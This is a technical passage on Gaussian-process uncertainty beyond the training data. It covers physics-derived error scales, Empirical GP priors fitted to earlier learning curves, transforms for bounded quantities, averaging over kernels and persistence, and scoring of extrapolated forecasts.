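A learned scale transfers better when it depends on a variable whose range the training data cover. Risser and colleagues modelled daily maximum temperatures across the United States, with the signal variance and length scales as functions of elevation. A new station may be far from all the others but at an elevation similar to theirs. At 1,444 stations held out from fitting, their average error over 60 days was 2.62 °C, compared with 2.79 to 3.04 °C for three GP approximations. Their kernel also includes a component that sets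 many covariances to zero, so elevation may not be the only reason for the lower error. The held-out stations are also within the United States, so the result provides little evidence about extrapolation.

### Where physics supplies the scale

In nuclear physics, theory can determine how g grows. An effective field theory describes a system by a series of corrections, each smaller than the one before. Physicists calculate the first few and need an error bar for the rest, the truncation error. Melendez, Furnstahl and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Correlated Truncation Errors in Effective Field Theory*, write the prediction of order k as

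y_k(x) = y_ref(x) Σ_{n ≤ k} c_n(x) Q(x)ⁿ.

Here y_ref(x) is a reference size for the quantity, and Q(x) is the expansion parameter, a number below one that measures how much each further order shrinks. Dividing these two factors out of the known corrections leaves the coefficients c_n(x), which should all be of order one. Melendez and colleagues treat the coefficient curves as independent draws from one GP with mean zero, variance c̄² and, in their examples, a stationary correlation. (They also allow a nonzero mean.) The truncation error is the sum of all the terms beyond order k, and its variance is a geometric series:

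c̄² y_ref(x)² Q(x)^(2(k+1)) / (1 − Q(x)²).

Each term in the sum has a kernel of the form g(x)g(x')k₀(x, x') with g = y_ref Qⁿ, so the total kernel is a sum of scaled stationary kernels. The known orders affect the error bar only through the fitted c̄ and length scale, and through Q if the user estimates it too.

Göttling, Hoff and colleagues (2025), in *Neutron star crust and outer core equation of state*, apply the method to the energy of dense nuclear matter. Their Q is the Fermi momentum, the momentum of the fastest particles in the matter, divided by 600 MeV, the scale at which they expect the theory to break down. As a first reference energy they take 16 MeV × (n/n₀)^(2/3) per particle, where n is the density and n₀ is the saturation density found inside heavy nuclei. With c̄ = 1, the formula gives these truncation errors for pure neutron matter:

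| Density | Q | Standard deviation, terms up to Q³ known | Standard deviation, terms up to Q⁴ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 n₀ | 0.44 | 0.41 MeV | 0.18 MeV |
| n₀ | 0.55 | 1.8 MeV | 0.99 MeV |
| 2 n₀ | 0.70 | 8.3 MeV | 5.8 MeV |

Quadrupling the density multiplies the last column by 32. The error bar would become infinite at Q = 1, about six times the saturation density, where the theory makes no usable prediction. When a user fits the coefficients at low density, the growth of the error bar at higher density therefore comes from the theory, whereas the growth given by a fitted polynomial for log g would have no theoretical basis.

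An error scale that grows with the input also changes how much weight each measurement deserves. *Inference of the low-energy constants in Δ-full chiral effective field theory* (2023) fits the theory's constants to 2,087 scattering measurements and includes the truncation error, which increases with the scattering energy. Because errors at neighbouring energies are correlated, the measurements count as only about 841 independent ones.

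The error bars depend on choices the theory leaves open. Göttling and colleagues found that their first reference energy, which does not depend on the proton fraction, made the band too wide for pure neutron matter and too narrow for matter with nearly equal numbers of protons and neutrons. Three-nucleon forces are stronger in the nearly balanced matter, and adding a term for them raises its reference energy at 2n₀ from 25 to 41 MeV, which widens the band by 63% if c̄ stays the same.

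Another assumption to check is that the coefficients are stationary. *Assessing Correlated Truncation Errors in Modern Nucleon-Nucleon Potentials* (2024) reports that a GP stationary in scattering angle and energy was inadequate. Choosing different input variables and using consistent values for the theory's momentum scales made the coefficients approximately stationary, but only for momenta above the pion mass.

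Successive orders allow a check that most extrapolations lack, because the error bar at one order should contain the next correction at the stated rate. Göttling and colleagues found acceptable coverage overall, but the leading-order band was too narrow because three-nucleon forces first appear two orders later and the leading order contains no sign of them. In *Bayesian analysis of proton-proton fusion in chiral effective field theory* (2026), by contrast, the predicted error was much larger than the actual difference between two successive orders.

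### A scale that closes the error bars

The next case also takes its scale from physical knowledge, but here g goes to zero where the data run out. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) study a parton distribution function, which describes how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. The input x is the fraction of the proton's momentum that a quark carries, between 0 and 1. They model f(x) = xT₃(x), where T₃(x) is the distribution of up quarks and antiquarks minus that of down quarks and antiquarks.

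They run a closure test, which uses simulated data from a known true function. They choose T₃ from NNPDF4.0, an existing analysis of many experiments. From it they compute 248 measurements at the same settings as BCDMS, a real scattering experiment, and add one random draw of noise with the experiment's full error covariance C. The measurements cover x from about 0.07 to 0.75. Each is a known weighted sum of the values of f on a grid of 50 points, so the GP formulas still apply, with WKWᵀ + C in place of K + σ²I, where W holds the weights.

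The model is

f(x) = x^α (1 − x)^β h(x),

where h has one of five kernels: Gaussian, Gibbs, or Matérn with ν = 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2. Distances are differences in log x. In the Matérn-1/2 version, α = 1/2 and a length scale of 2 would make x^α h(x) a Brownian motion in x, as shown above. Instead of fixing α and β, Elmer and colleagues sample them along with the kernel's hyperparameters, with α between 0.1 and 1.1 and β between 1.7 and 3.5.

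The prefactor is justified because T₃ must vanish at x = 1 and must not grow too fast near x = 0. It also substantially improved the fit where there are data, since without it none of the kernels fully reproduced the peak of the true curve. Among the representative models compared directly, the GP with the Gaussian kernel came closest to the truth.

The variance of f is x^(2α)(1 − x)^(2β) times that of h, and the variance of h cannot exceed its plateau. The error bars therefore shrink to zero at both ends of the range, whatever the data. At small x they miss the true curve. Neural networks with the same prefactor, trained on noise-free data, missed it there too, so noise was not the cause. Elmer and colleagues attribute the error to the exponent. In their GP fits, the posterior for α peaks near 1, close to the upper edge of the allowed range, which makes f fall roughly in proportion to x.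 At small x, physicists usually expect Regge behaviour, T₃ ∝ x^(−1/2), which corresponds to α = 0.5.

Between x = 0.07 and x = 0.0001, x^α falls by a factor of 700 if α = 1 but only about 26 if α = 0.5. If the truth follows α = 0.5 and the model uses α = 1, a true value one prior standard deviation from zero at x = 0.07 is about 26 prior standard deviations from zero at x = 0.0001, so coverage there is almost zero.

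Dividing f by x gives T₃ = x^(α−1)(1 − x)^β h. For α = 1, the prior variance of T₃ is nearly constant at small x, which is the same plateau as before, whereas a Regge-like T₃ keeps growing as x decreases. For α = 1, the band can therefore appear to close in a plot of f but level off in a plot of T₃.

Sampling α did not prevent the failure, because the measurements stop at x = 0.07 and the posterior reflects what fits the curve above that point. In Elmer and colleagues' neural networks, fits with α = 0.5 and α = 1 agreed where there were data but differed substantially below x = 0.07, in both the central curve and the width of the band. In a separate comparison, a group of networks trained on many noisy copies of the data had error bars that grew towards small x and contained the truth, even with the prefactor. A network's output can grow as x falls and partly cancel x^α, whereas a stationary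 h can do this only within the limits of its σ_f.

### A calibration score inside the data

Elmer and colleagues test calibration with a normalised bias, R_b. Let e be the column of differences between the model's mean prediction and the noise-free truth at the 248 measured points, and let C_m be the covariance matrix of the model's own uncertainty about those predictions. They keep only the m directions in which C_m has the most variance, enough to account for 99.9% of the total, and compute

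R_b = √(eᵀ C_m⁺ e / m),

where C_m⁺ is the inverse of C_m restricted to those directions. If the error bars are right, R_b is about 1, give or take 1/√(2m). A larger value indicates overconfidence and a smaller one indicates error bars that are too wide. They also compute it from the variances alone, ignoring the correlations between predictions.

| Model | R_b | R_b ignoring correlations | Directions m | Expected scatter of R_b |
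|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP, Gaussian kernel | 1.08 | 0.38 | 4 | 0.35 |
| GP, Gibbs kernel | 0.86 | 0.53 | 6 | 0.29 |
| GP, Matérn-1/2 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 14 | 0.19 |
| GP, Matérn-3/2 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 7 | 0.27 |
| GP, Matérn-5/2 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Networks, one noisy data set | 2.84 | 3.13 | 11 | 0.21 |
| Networks, many noisy copies | 0.74 | 0.59 | 7 | 0.27 |
| Tangent kernel, untrained network | 9.51 | 7.86 | 4 | 0.35 |
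| Tangent kernel, trained network | 0.67 | 0.67 | 19 | 0.16 |

The last two rows are GPs whose kernel comes from the gradients of a neural network with respect to its weights. Networks that all train on the same noisy data set score high because their error bars leave out the noise in that data. All five GPs with standard kernels look well calibrated, though the error bars for Matérn-1/2 are slightly wide.

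These scores cover only the region with data, x ≥ 0.07, so the same GPs score well and miss the truth at small x. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak even within the data region. With m = 4, a correct model scores between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases, so the Gaussian kernel's error bars could be a third too narrow without producing an unusual score. All the scores come from a single draw of the noise, and a different draw visibly changed some of the reconstructed curves.

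To probe smaller x, Elmer and colleagues inserted each reconstructed T₃ into predictions for HERA, a former electron–proton collider, and compared the predictions with HERA data simulated from the same truth. The Gaussian-kernel GP changed the goodness of fit by less than 2% of its expected random variation in both data sets. Only the untrained tangent kernel clearly failed, changing the fit by about five times that variation in one data set. But T₃ contributes little to what HERA measures, so a GP can pass this test even if its uncertainty band misses the true T₃ at small x.

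## Choosing how fast the uncertainty should grow

Few users have a physical theory that supplies the scale of their error bars. Without one, a single record is not enough to set the growth rate, because readings inside the training range do not determine the signal variance σ_f² or the length scale. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as measurements of similar functions or a known limit on the quantity. A user who has neither can average over several growth rates.

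### A prior estimated from earlier curves

Someone who has trained a thousand machine-learning models knows how far apart their accuracies were after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and can use that spread to set the error bar for the next model. Lin and colleagues turn this idea into a GP prior, which they call an Empirical GP. If S earlier curves f₁, …, f_S are known at every input, the prior mean m(x) is their average at x and the kernel is their sample covariance:

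k(x, x') = (1/S) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − m(x)) (fᵢ(x') − m(x')).

The prior variance at x is therefore how much the earlier curves differed at x, and its growth doesn't follow a fixed formula. It grows in proportion to distance if the curves diverged like random walks, and stays small if they all levelled off at similar values.

Lin and colleagues prove that, as S grows, this prior converges to the GP with the true mean and covariance of the process behind the curves. Among all GPs, that one is closest to the process in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It can still describe the process poorly. If most training runs end near 90% accuracy and a few collapse to 10%, a Gaussian forecast is symmetric around an average that few runs end near.

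The number of earlier curves, S, limits the prior in two ways. If the curves are Gaussian, the estimated variance at any input has a relative standard error of about √(2/(S − 1)), which is 4% with 1,000 curves and 41% with 13. The kernel is also degenerate, like the linear kernel, because it only allows functions that are the mean m(x) plus a weighted sum of the S centred curves. The centred curves sum to zero, so at most S − 1 of them are independent, and S − 1 exact readings of a new curve will generally reduce its predictive variance to zero everywhere.

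### Earlier curves with gaps

Real records rarely share the same inputs. For dense series, Lin and colleagues interpolate linearly between neighbouring readings. For sparse ones, they choose M reference points and treat each curve's values there as unknown, with a mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ that all the curves share. A curve's value at any input x is then a weighted sum of its reference values, with weights W = k_base(x, Z) k_base(Z, Z)⁻¹, where Z is the set of reference points and the base kernel k_base is an ordinary stationary kernel.

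An expectation-maximisation procedure estimates μ and Σ by repeating two steps:

1. Using the current μ and Σ, compute for each earlier curve the posterior mean mᵢ and posterior covariance Cᵢ of its reference values, given its own readings.
2. Set μ to the average of the mᵢ, and set Σ to the average of Cᵢ + (mᵢ − μ)(mᵢ − μ)ᵀ.

The term Cᵢ matters for the error bars. If a training run stopped at epoch 10, the first step fills in its value at epoch 50 with a best guess. Such guesses scatter less than real outcomes do, and adding Cᵢ restores the missing scatter.

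Beyond the reference points, the weights W go to zero because the base kernel is stationary. The prior variance WΣWᵀ then goes to zero as well, so the model is most certain exactly where nobody has any data. Lin and colleagues note that a similar method from 2004 had the same defect. Their correction interpolates only the difference between the learned covariance and the base kernel:

k(x, x') = k_base(x, x') + W_x (Σ − k_base(Z, Z)) W_x'ᵀ.

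This prior covariance equals Σ at the reference points and approaches the base kernel far from them. With one reference point, the prior variance at an input is ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²)σ_b², where s² is the learned variance at the reference point, σ_b² is the base kernel's signal variance, and ρ is the base kernel's correlation between the input and the reference point.

The table uses s² = 25, σ_b² = 9 and a Matérn-1/2 base kernel. Its last column replaces the base kernel with Brownian motion with the same short-range variance of 18 per length scale.

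| Distance past the reference point | Prior variance without correction | With correction, Matérn-1/2 base | With correction, Brownian base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| ℓ | 3.4 | 11.2 | 43 |
| 3ℓ | 0.06 | 9.0 | 79 |
| 10ℓ | 0.00 | 9.0 | 205 |

The correction prevents the collapse, but with a stationary base kernel the uncertainty still levels off. Here it falls from 25 to 9, so any growth in the earlier curves does not continue past the range they cover. Lin and colleagues define the method with a stationary base kernel, but their proof that the corrected kernel is valid covers any base kernel, including the Brownian one, which they did not test.

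### Stock prices, carbon dioxide and forecasting benchmarks

Lin and colleagues first tested their method on two single series with no earlier examples. They cut each record into many shorter windows and treated them as separate curves. For the S&P 500 stock index, they took windows from 1930 to 2010, converted prices to logarithms and shifted each window to start at zero. The forecast was almost the same as that of a random walk with drift in the log price, although the method does not assume a random walk. For carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, with windows from 1975 to 2010, the root-mean-square error was 21% lower than that of a kernel Rasmussen had designed by hand for these data.

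As with the empirical variogram, overlapping windows provide limited information because they share data. Eighty years contain only four non-overlapping twenty-year windows, so the variance at a twenty-year horizon is estimated from about four independent examples. The method also assumes that future windows will resemble past ones.

In a wider test, Lin and colleagues ranked 16 models by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on each of the 97 forecasting data sets in GIFT-Eval. The Empirical GP had an average rank of 7.6, against 10.9 for a GP with a spectral mixture kernel and 12.4 for one with a Gaussian kernel. All three learned from the same windows, so the difference comes from the form of the prior. The Empirical GP also outranked the five classical statistical methods and four of the eight neural networks, but the best network had an average rank of 3.1. On economic and financial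 series, the Empirical GP's average rank was 8.7, against 3.5 for Auto Arima, which chooses from a family of classical models that includes random walks.

Learning curves are the natural application, since laboratories have many of them. LCBench contains accuracy curves over 50 epochs for 2,000 network configurations on each of 35 data sets. Lin and colleagues held out 1,000 curves per data set for testing and cut short 40% of the earlier curves to imitate runs stopped early. They compared the Empirical GP with LC-PFN, a neural network trained in advance to extrapolate learning curves, and with the rule that accuracy stays at its last observed value. They also fitted a power law, which came last in almost every comparison.

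| Share of the curve observed | Average CRPS rank, Empirical GP | LC-PFN | Last observed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 | 2.00 | 3.03 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 1.63 | 2.83 |
| 70% | 1.60 | 2.57 | 1.83 |
| 90% | 1.89 | 2.97 | 1.14 |

The learned prior helps most when the new curve has just begun. At 40%, the Empirical GP and LC-PFN performed similarly, with the Empirical GP having the lower CRPS on 21 of the 35 data sets. At 90%, repeating the last value was better than using the Empirical GP. The two methods' root-mean-square errors ranked almost equally (1.57 and 1.54), which suggests that the Empirical GP's error bars were too wide for most curves. One plausible reason is that a GP's predictive variance does not depend on the measured values, so a run that has settled gets the same error bar as one that is still fluctuating.

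### Predicting how a training run will end

*Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the Empirical GP to recommendation models at Meta. Engineers there want to know whether a change to a model, such as a new input feature, will lower its final loss, but a full training run for each candidate takes thousands of GPU-hours. Wesanekar and colleagues instead train a scaled-down version on less data and use the GP to predict its final loss. The GP extrapolates only over training time. Applying the result to the full-size model requires a separate assumption, that the gap in loss between the candidate and the current version carries over.

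The prior comes from 13 earlier curves for one model and 9 for another, a foundation model that uses about 35 times as much computation per prediction. The table gives the average error of the predicted gap, as a multiple of the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

| Model and prediction task | Changes held out for testing | Error using the small run's gap directly | Error using the Empirical GP |
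|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, clicks | 14 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Foundation model, clicks (first task) | 7 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| Foundation model, clicks (second task) | 7 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Foundation model, conversions | 7 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

The small runs used 88% less computation than full ones for the first model and 79% less for the second. The improvement on the smaller model is small compared with the reported standard errors of 0.78 and 0.66, and Wesanekar and colleagues call it "indicative". They also tested four public models, each scaled down in six ways. The GP lowered the error in 23 of the 24 combinations and left it unchanged in the other, though it often did not improve the ranking of the candidates.

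Wesanekar and colleagues use the error bars to decide when to distrust a prediction. They divide the predicted standard deviation by the predicted loss, average this ratio over the forecast period, and reject the prediction if the average exceeds a threshold that depends on the task. If they reject it, the engineers must run the full training.

This rule depends on error bars estimated from only 13 curves. The kernel Wesanekar and colleagues give is the plain sample covariance of those curves, with no residual correction, so it has at most 12 independent directions. Once a run has more than a dozen nearly exact readings, the error bar consists almost entirely of the assumed noise, even if the new curve has a shape that none of the earlier ones had. A second filter partly guards against this by rejecting the prediction unless the new curve's correlation with at least one earlier curve, over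 the period observed so far, reaches 0.9999. Wesanekar and colleagues describe the uncertainty as calibrated, but they report only errors and rank correlations, which do not measure coverage.

### Quantities with a limit

For a bounded quantity such as accuracy, the usual remedy is to model the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which maps proportions between 0 and 1 to the whole real line, and then convert the ends of the interval back to proportions.

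Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% at the last epoch and its logit follows a random walk with variance 0.01 per epoch. Near 90%, this corresponds to a random walk in accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points per epoch. The two random walks give similar predictions at first, but their predictions diverge over later epochs.

| Epochs ahead | 95% interval, random walk in accuracy | 95% interval, random walk in the logit |
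|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% |
| 100 | 72% to 108% | 56% to 98% |
| 1,000 | 34% to 146% | 2% to 99.98% |

The logit keeps the interval inside the possible range, but letting its uncertainty grow without limit still gives unreasonable forecasts. At 10,000 epochs the logit has a standard deviation of 10, and the forecast gives a 47% chance of an accuracy above 95% and a 30% chance of one below 5%, which leaves only 23% for everything in between. If every proportion is equally likely, the logit has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.8. A much larger standard deviation puts most of the probability near 0 and 1. For a learning curve, a stationary kernel on the logit whose standard deviation levels off below 1.8 is often the better choice.

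The noise variance must also change with the measured accuracy, because a small error in p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the logit. A standard deviation of half a percentage point in accuracy becomes about 0.02 in the logit at an accuracy of 50% and 0.5 at 99%. A measured accuracy of exactly 100% has an infinite logit, so the user has to move it slightly below 100%.

For a positive quantity without an upper limit, such as a price, the logarithm serves the same purpose. It also suits an error rate well below 100%, although the interval can eventually pass 100%. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, point out that exponentiating both ends of an interval for the logarithm gives an interval for the quantity itself. Suppose a price is 100 and its logarithm follows a random walk whose variance grows by 0.04 per year. After 25 years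 the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, and the 95% interval for the price runs from 14 to 710. After 100 years it runs from 2 to about 5,000.

Exponentiating the centre of the forecast gives the median price, which is 100 in both cases, rather than the mean. The mean is exp(V/2) times the median, where V is the variance of the logarithm, so it is 165 after 25 years and 739 after 100. If V grows in proportion to time, the expected price grows exponentially even though the logarithm has no upward drift.

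### Taking the logarithm of the input

Some functions change quickly at first and more slowly later. A learning curve may change as much between epochs 1 and 2 as between epochs 25 and 50. A stationary kernel on u = log x models this behavior because its covariance depends only on the ratio x/x'. In terms of x, the effective length scale grows in proportion to x.

The transformation delays the plateau without removing it. With a Matérn-1/2 kernel in u, length scale λ and an exact last reading at x_n, the predictive variance is

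V(x) = σ_f² (1 − (x_n/x)^(2/λ)).

If the data end at x_n = 100 and λ = 1, V reaches 75% of σ_f² at x = 200 and 99% at x = 1,000. With λ = 3, it reaches 37% at x = 200 and 99% only at x = 100,000. The ratio x/x_n matters when choosing λ, because a forecast at ten times x_n can already be near the plateau.

The variance of a Brownian motion in u never levels off, but it grows only as q log(x/x_n), so going from x = 100 to 200 adds as much variance as going from 100,000 to 200,000. This slow growth is right only if the function's changes fade as x increases. The logarithm also requires positive inputs, so if a curve starts at x = 0, its inputs need a small shift, which affects the earliest part of the curve most.

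### Averaging over length scales and kernels

A user with neither earlier curves nor a known limit can average the predictions from several priors, weighting each prior by its posterior probability. *Scalable Lévy Process Priors for Spectral Kernel Learning* (Jang, Loeb and colleagues, 2018) does this for stationary kernels. It models the spectral density as a sum of sharp peaks whose number, positions, widths and heights are unknown. A sampler adds, removes and changes peaks in proportion to how well the resulting kernels explain the data, and the forecast is the average over the sampled kernels.

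They trained on the first 96 months of an airline passenger series and held out the next 48. The averaged 95% band contained all the held-out readings. The band from a single fitted spectral mixture kernel was narrower, and the readings often approached or crossed its upper edge. This shows that a single fitted kernel leaves out a relevant part of the uncertainty, but one series is not enough to tell whether the wider band had the right width.

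Averaging forecasts gives a variance equal to the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Far from the data, every stationary kernel predicts the prior mean, so the variance of the means disappears and the total variance approaches the average of the kernels' plateaus. That average can be very high if the prior on the length scale ℓ allows large values. Suppose the last reading equals the prior mean, and the data fix σ_f²/ℓ at 0.1 for a Matérn-1/2 kernel but hardly distinguish between length scales above 10. The table averages over ℓ with a prior that is uniform in log ℓ.

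| Distance past the data | Variance of a random walk | Average over ℓ from 10 to 1,000 | Average over ℓ from 10 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 20 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 21 | 94 |
| Limit | unlimited | 21.5 | 1,086 |

Averaging over length scales makes the variance keep rising until the distance reaches the longest length scale in the prior. The user's upper limit on ℓ therefore sets the distance at which the variance levels off, and the data have almost no influence on it.

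Averaging also moves the centre of the forecast. Suppose a quantity keeps either 50% or 90% of its deviation from the mean at each step, with equal probability. One step ahead, the averaged forecast keeps 70% of the current deviation. Ten steps ahead it keeps 17%, whereas a quantity that always kept 70% would retain only 3%. At long range, the forecast depends almost entirely on the 90% case, because in the 50% case the deviation has nearly vanished. The working paper *Forecasting with Uncertain Persistence* describes this effect in financial forecasts, which may therefore react too little to news at short horizons and too much at long ones.

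### Averaging over degrees of persistence

Müller and Watson average over how fast the uncertainty grows. They forecast the average of an economic series, such as annual growth in GDP per person, over the next few decades. A parameter d describes how persistent the series is. At d = 0, growth in one decade helps predict growth in the next only by helping to estimate the long-run average. At d = 1, the growth rate follows a random walk.

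Log GDP is the sum of the growth rates, and its forecast variance at horizon h grows as h^(2d+1). At d = 0 log GDP is a random walk, and at d = 1 it behaves like integrated Brownian motion. Müller and Watson use a uniform prior on d between −0.4 and 1, which covers exponents from 0.2 to 3. Doubling the horizon multiplies the variance by 1.15 at d = −0.4 and by 8 at d = 1.

From quarterly series for 1947 to 2014, they keep only the overall average and twelve averages weighted by slow cosine waves. They deliberately discard the rest because short-run movements could favour a value of d that describes the short run well but the long run badly. Estimating q from neighbouring readings and extrapolating with the wrong exponent carries the same danger.

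With so little information, d remains uncertain. For GDP growth, values from −0.4 to 0.2 all fit reasonably well, while values above 0.6 make the data at least twenty times less probable than d = 0 does. For inflation, the best value is 0.65, which makes the data about ten times as probable as d = 0 does. The averaged GDP forecast is skewed towards low growth because the larger values of d widen the distribution and give more weight to the slow growth at the end of the sample.

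The averaged intervals have the right coverage on average over the prior, but not necessarily for any particular d. For forecasts half as long as the record, Müller and Watson calculate that a 90% interval covers only 81% of outcomes at the least favourable value of d, and a 67% interval only 55%. They therefore construct wider intervals that reach the stated coverage in the worst case, over a family of models that also includes damped random walks. If d follows the prior, the wider 90% and 67% intervals cover 94% and 73% of outcomes on average.

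Comparing two models shows where the shortfall comes from. One is a damped random walk with σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 10, and the other is an undamped random walk whose variance grows by 0.2 per unit. Both forecast 100 units past a last reading of zero.

| Posterior probability of the undamped walk | Half-width of the 95% interval | Coverage if the walk is damped | Coverage if it is undamped |
|---|---|---|---|
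| 0% | 1.96 | 95% | 34% |
| 22% | 5.4 | 100% | 78% |
| 50% | 7.4 | 100% | 90% |
| 100% | 8.8 | 100% | 95% |

The second row corresponds to data that are 3.5 times as probable under the damped walk, which is the typical strength of evidence from a record 50 units long. The averaged interval is far too wide if the walk is damped and too narrow if it is not. Its 95% coverage holds for the mixture of the two models, not for either one alone.

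Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested Müller and Watson's averaged model on 136 annual series from up to 18 countries, most about 150 years long. They made forecasts from each year after the first 48 and checked how often the 68% interval contained the later average. They sorted the series into 92 that plausibly return to a fixed mean, such as GDP growth, and 44 that plausibly drift, such as interest rates. Interval widths in the table are relative to those of a model that treats every year as independent, and all the figures are medians.

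| Horizon | Model | Coverage, mean-reverting series | Relative width | Coverage, drifting series | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Averaged over d | 73% | 1.6 | 56% | 2.4 |
| 10 years | Random walk | 95% | 6.6 | 70% | 2.9 |
| 25 years | Averaged over d | 67% | 1.7 | 39% | 3.8 |
| 25 years | Random walk | 98% | 14 | 72% | 6.5 |
| 50 years | Averaged over d | 58% | 1.8 | 33% | 5.2 |
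| 50 years | Random walk | 100% | 24 | 78% | 12 |

For mean-reverting series, averaging over d works well up to 25 years, and assuming a random walk makes the intervals about eight times as wide for no benefit. For drifting series, the averaged model is clearly overconfident even though its prior includes d = 1. The median estimate of d for long-term interest rates is exactly 1, the upper end of the allowed range, so including smaller values in the average makes the interval too narrow. Someone who knows that interest rates drift would do better to build that into the model than to average over d.

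Lunsford and West also scored each interval by its width plus 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, so lower scores are better. At 25 years, the random walk scored slightly worse than the averaged model for drifting series (0.83 against 0.75), because its better coverage required much wider intervals. For mean-reverting series it scored much worse (4.99 against 1.02). At 50 years, coverage varied so much between series that they considered no model well calibrated. The evidence at that horizon is thin, because each series contains at most two forecasts that do not overlap, and wars and bouts of inflation hit many countries at once.

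### What excess width costs in Bayesian optimisation

In Bayesian optimisation, an uncertainty band that is too wide wastes experiments. A common rule is to choose the input with the highest value of μ(x) + 2√V(x), the predicted mean plus two standard deviations.

Suppose someone is looking for the warmest point on a 200-kilometre road and has exact readings at every kilometre from 0 to 50, and the last reading is 2 degrees below average. With a Matérn-1/2 kernel, σ_f = 3 degrees and ℓ = 10 km, the rule's score is 5.99 at kilometre 100 and 6.00 at kilometres 150 and 200. The last two scores differ by less than 0.0001, so the choice between them depends on how the software breaks near-ties. If the last reading is 2 degrees above average instead, the score peaks at 6.3 near kilometre 61, because the model predicts above-average temperatures just past the data.

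With Brownian motion of the same short-range variance, 1.8 degrees² per kilometre, and a last reading 2 degrees below average, the score is 17 at kilometre 100, 25 at 150 and 31 at 200, so the rule measures at the end of the road. After that reading, the uncertainty is greatest near the middle of the gap, and the rule measures close to kilometre 125 next. With one input, measuring at the end first uses one or two experiments, and the search then fills the gap sensibly.

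The problem is much worse with many inputs. A search over ten inputs, each with a lower and an upper limit, covers a box with 1,024 corners. The corners are the points farthest from readings near the centre, and a reading at one corner leaves most of the others very uncertain. If the variance grows quickly, a search limited to 100 experiments may use almost all of them on extreme settings unless the predicted mean there is poor. A stationary kernel whose length scale is longer than the box can have the same effect, since its variance is still rising at the edges.

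One remedy is to limit each step directly. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Goswami, 2026) covers searches for stable molecular structures and the barriers between them. Goswami writes that the GP's variance is "not a direct measure of accuracy" and uses it mainly to detect regions with too few calculations. A separate trust radius caps the distance to the next calculation, and the procedure adjusts it according to how accurate the GP has been so far, so the search never relies on error bars far from its data. This works because these searches only need a good model near the current structure. A search for the best point anywhere in a large region still has to compare distant points, so it needs a variance that grows at roughly the right rate.

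## How the designs compare outside the training range

Error bars that grow away from the data can still be too narrow or too wide, so their width has to be checked on held-out data outside the training range. Few published comparisons do this. Many use test points inside the training range, and others score only the predicted mean.

### Holding out the far end

A random test split cannot distinguish a variance that levels off from one that keeps growing, because the test points lie too close to the training data. If someone has a thermometer reading at every kilometre of the road from 0 to 50 and sets aside ten at random, nearly every test reading has a training reading one kilometre away. In the earlier fits to a random walk, the models almost agreed one unit from the data and differed by a factor of more than eight at a hundred units.

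*Differentiable Compositional Kernel Learning for Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes its random splits as tests of interpolation. A second test sorts the data along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most, and holds out the lowest and highest fifteenth. The paper chooses the number of components in a spectral mixture kernel by repeating this split within the training data, so that choice also depends on how well the model extrapolates. When there are many input variables, this split tests extrapolation in only one direction.

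*Evolving Gaussian Process kernels from elementary mathematical expressions* (2019) tests extrapolation by training on the first 90% of each time series and predicting the last 10%. It scores predictions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), which ignores the predicted variance, so two predictions with the same mean would get the same score even if one had an error bar of ±0.1 and the other ±100.

The held-out stretch must also be as long as the forecasts the user needs. Holding out the last 10% of a 50-unit record tests forecasts only up to 5 units past the training data. In the earlier random-walk example, the Matérn-1/2 kernel's 95% interval covers 88% of outcomes at 5 units but only 34% at 100 units.

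### Scoring the width as well as the mean

Coverage, computed separately at each distance from the training data, shows directly whether the intervals are too narrow. But very wide intervals have high coverage, so a test also needs a proper score, meaning one on which no forecast does better on average than the true distribution.

The log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which appeared in earlier comparisons, are both proper. For a Gaussian forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, and an outcome y, the log score is

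½ log(2πs²) + (y − m)² / (2s²).

The first term penalises wide forecasts, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to s. The CRPS is

∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where F(t) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most t, and 1{y ≤ t} is one if the outcome is at most t and zero otherwise. A perfect forecast would jump from zero to one exactly at y, and the CRPS measures the squared gap between F and that jump. Its units are those of y, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

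The two scores penalize overconfidence very differently. The table gives their average values in the random-walk example, where the true function's variance grows by 0.2 per unit of distance and the Matérn-1/2 kernel has σ_f = 1 and ℓ = 10. Lower scores are better.

| Distance | Log score, Matérn-1/2 | Log score, true random walk | CRPS, Matérn-1/2 | CRPS, true random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
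| 1 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 5.92 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.78 |
| 100 | 10.92 | 2.92 | 3.09 | 2.52 |

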